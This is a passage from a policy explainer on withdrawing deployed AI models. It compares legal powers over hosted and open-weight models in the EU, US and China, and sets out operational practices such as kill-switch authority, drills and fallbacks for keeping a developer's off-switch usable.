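The same rules fit a gated download much better, because whoever receives the weights has the technology. They fit public weights worst, because they exempt widely distributed software and because in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. US export law is therefore strongest just before a developer hands over the weights.

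Congress is considering broader powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, none of them law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, the only point at which a regulator can fully control an open model. A developer in another country could still release one without approval.

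Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate bill on AI kill switches, but Congress had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Anyone hosting a model can easily meet a requirement to keep a kill switch, but no one can meet it after publishing the weights. So any such law has to exempt open models or, in effect, ban them.

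| Power | Against a hosted model | Against public weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU provider's duty (Article 20) | Can end the service at once | The provider can delete its own page and warn users |
| EU national authority (Article 79) | Can end the service in that country | Can stop products built on the model, but few private copies |
| European Commission (Article 93) | Can end the service across the EU | Can stop official downloads and put pressure on companies that modify the model |
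| US export order | Effective if the developer obeys, but legally doubtful | Little or none after publication |
| Proposed US regulator | Could block the model | Could block publication by developers within its reach |

### The dispute over restricting open weights

Because these powers are weak after publication, governments have begun to consider acting earlier. Tech Policy Press reports that in summer 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. On 24 July, technology companies replied with the letter described earlier, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s that now supports most of the internet. The comparison is a good argument for letting people inspect and improve models, but it addresses misuse less well, because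 faulty open-source software mostly harms people who chose to install it.

Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It is still hard to settle who decides which capabilities are dangerous. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety instead of ideology or commercial pressure. Most participants could accept this in principle, but a company that sells hosted models and one that sells chips would probably still disagree about which models should be open.

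Licensing could also conflict with free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech in US law, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech. In other fields, US courts have required censors to decide quickly and allow a prompt appeal. Similar requirements would also help developers, who could otherwise wait indefinitely for a decision.

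China is reconsidering open weights too. Its Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to a ban on public release, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers can still publish basic models freely, leading models face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay within China.

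On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but not API access. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open models.

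The American order of June 2026 cut off a hosted service, which the developer could have restricted later if the danger had proved real. The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the model itself, which nobody can reverse, and does not restrict hosted access. On recallability alone, the Chinese approach makes more sense. But it is meant to protect a national advantage, so it could restrict a harmless model that competitors want while allowing the transfer of a dangerous one that they don't.

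Hedlin argues that the United States should develop its own safer open models rather than leave the field to China. This has one clear advantage over a ban on using Chinese models, which would mainly stop law-abiding companies. But safer models help only if people choose to use them, which criminals won't do.

### Keeping the off-switch working

Whatever form of release a developer chooses, its power to withdraw the deployment weakens unless somebody maintains it. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out the basic maintenance work in a toolkit adapted from the way security teams respond to computer attacks. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

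To prepare, the developer of Lathe should first record each copy's version, the machines it runs on and who can stop it. It should also list the customers, products and agents that would fail without the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identifying safety-critical customers in advance, so that the developer can exempt them from a restriction. In their scenario of agents destabilising a small country, the company has a list of these customers, but still has to contact critical customers who aren't on it and discuss other systems they could use.

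The inventory has to include contracts. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to establish with customers beforehand that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model. Without such a term, the company's lawyers may spend the first hours of an emergency working out whether it can legally restrict or withdraw the model.

The next requirement is a named person with authority to stop the model, and a deputy for every hour of the week. A simple rule tells them when to act: stop if

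p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the harm that stopping now would prevent, and C is the cost of the stop. If a day's interruption would cost Lathe's customers €200,000 and a day of uncontrolled attacks would cost €10 million, the person on duty should stop the model whenever the chance is above 2 per cent. At that threshold, most stops will turn out to be false alarms if the evidence is usually weak. The company has to accept this in advance, since an employee who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for certainty.

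A drill shows whether the arrangement works. Suppose the company tests Lathe at 3am on a Sunday without warning the staff on duty. They acknowledge the alert after 6 minutes, spend 95 minutes reaching the executive who has to approve the stop, and then take 3 minutes to stop the model. A faster switch could save at most 3 of those 104 minutes. If the company lets the person on duty stop the model for 24 hours without approval, the next drill might take 10 minutes.

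The company can practice withdrawing a model without cutting off real customers by using a test group that has agreed to lose service for 15 minutes. Each drill should cover a different problem, such as an automatic stop that doesn't work, a partner that doesn't answer, or a single function that must be withdrawn while the rest stays on. It should also time the restoration, because staff will hesitate to stop a model if they don't know how to bring it back. Quarterly drills seem a reasonable minimum, with another after any major change to the servers.

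Customers also need a fallback. For Lathe, this could be the previous version, if it doesn't share the fault, or another company's model. Some customers may need only a procedure for people to write and check the code for a few days.

In an emergency, users will usually learn of a withdrawal as it happens instead of beforehand. The company in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario contacts customers by email and through the API's web page, and informs government agencies and other developers. The message should identify the affected version and tell users what to do about work the model has already done. Lathe's customers, for example, might need to check all code it wrote after a certain date, which is much easier if they label the code when they accept it.

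A developer that has published weights can do less. It can post a warning and a repaired version, and contact the holders it knows. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for signs of misuse in similar hosted models and checking altered versions on public sites. Either measure might give defenders an early warning, though neither would reveal what happens on private machines.

### Signs of failure

Unknown copies of a model are often the earliest sign that its developer is losing the power to withdraw it. An assessor can ask the engineers, the sales staff and the cloud partner separately how many copies exist. If their answers differ, somebody has a copy that the others don't know about, such as an old version left on a test server. The developer should treat the highest figure as the minimum until it can explain the difference.

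Asking for the date and timings of the last drill is an easy way to find out whether a switch has been tested. Neither a written procedure nor a drill from before the company moved to new servers counts as a test of the current system.

Dependence is harder to notice because it grows without anyone deciding it should. A hospital may first use Lathe to tidy up old programs and a year later need it to keep its appointment system running, while the developer sees only more requests. The developer can ask large customers every few months how long they could work without the model, and compare their answers with what happens during a short planned interruption. If a growing share couldn't manage for a day, withdrawal is becoming more disruptive, and the developer should help those customers prepare a fallback before it needs to shut the model off.

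The last sign is that nobody is willing to decide. O'Brien and colleagues point out that withdrawing a model can damage a company's reputation and finances and expose it to lawsuits, while less careful competitors gain customers. Industry-wide rules would reduce this pressure because rivals would have to withdraw their models under the same conditions. Until such rules exist, an assessor can ask who last restricted a model against commercial advice and what happened to that person.
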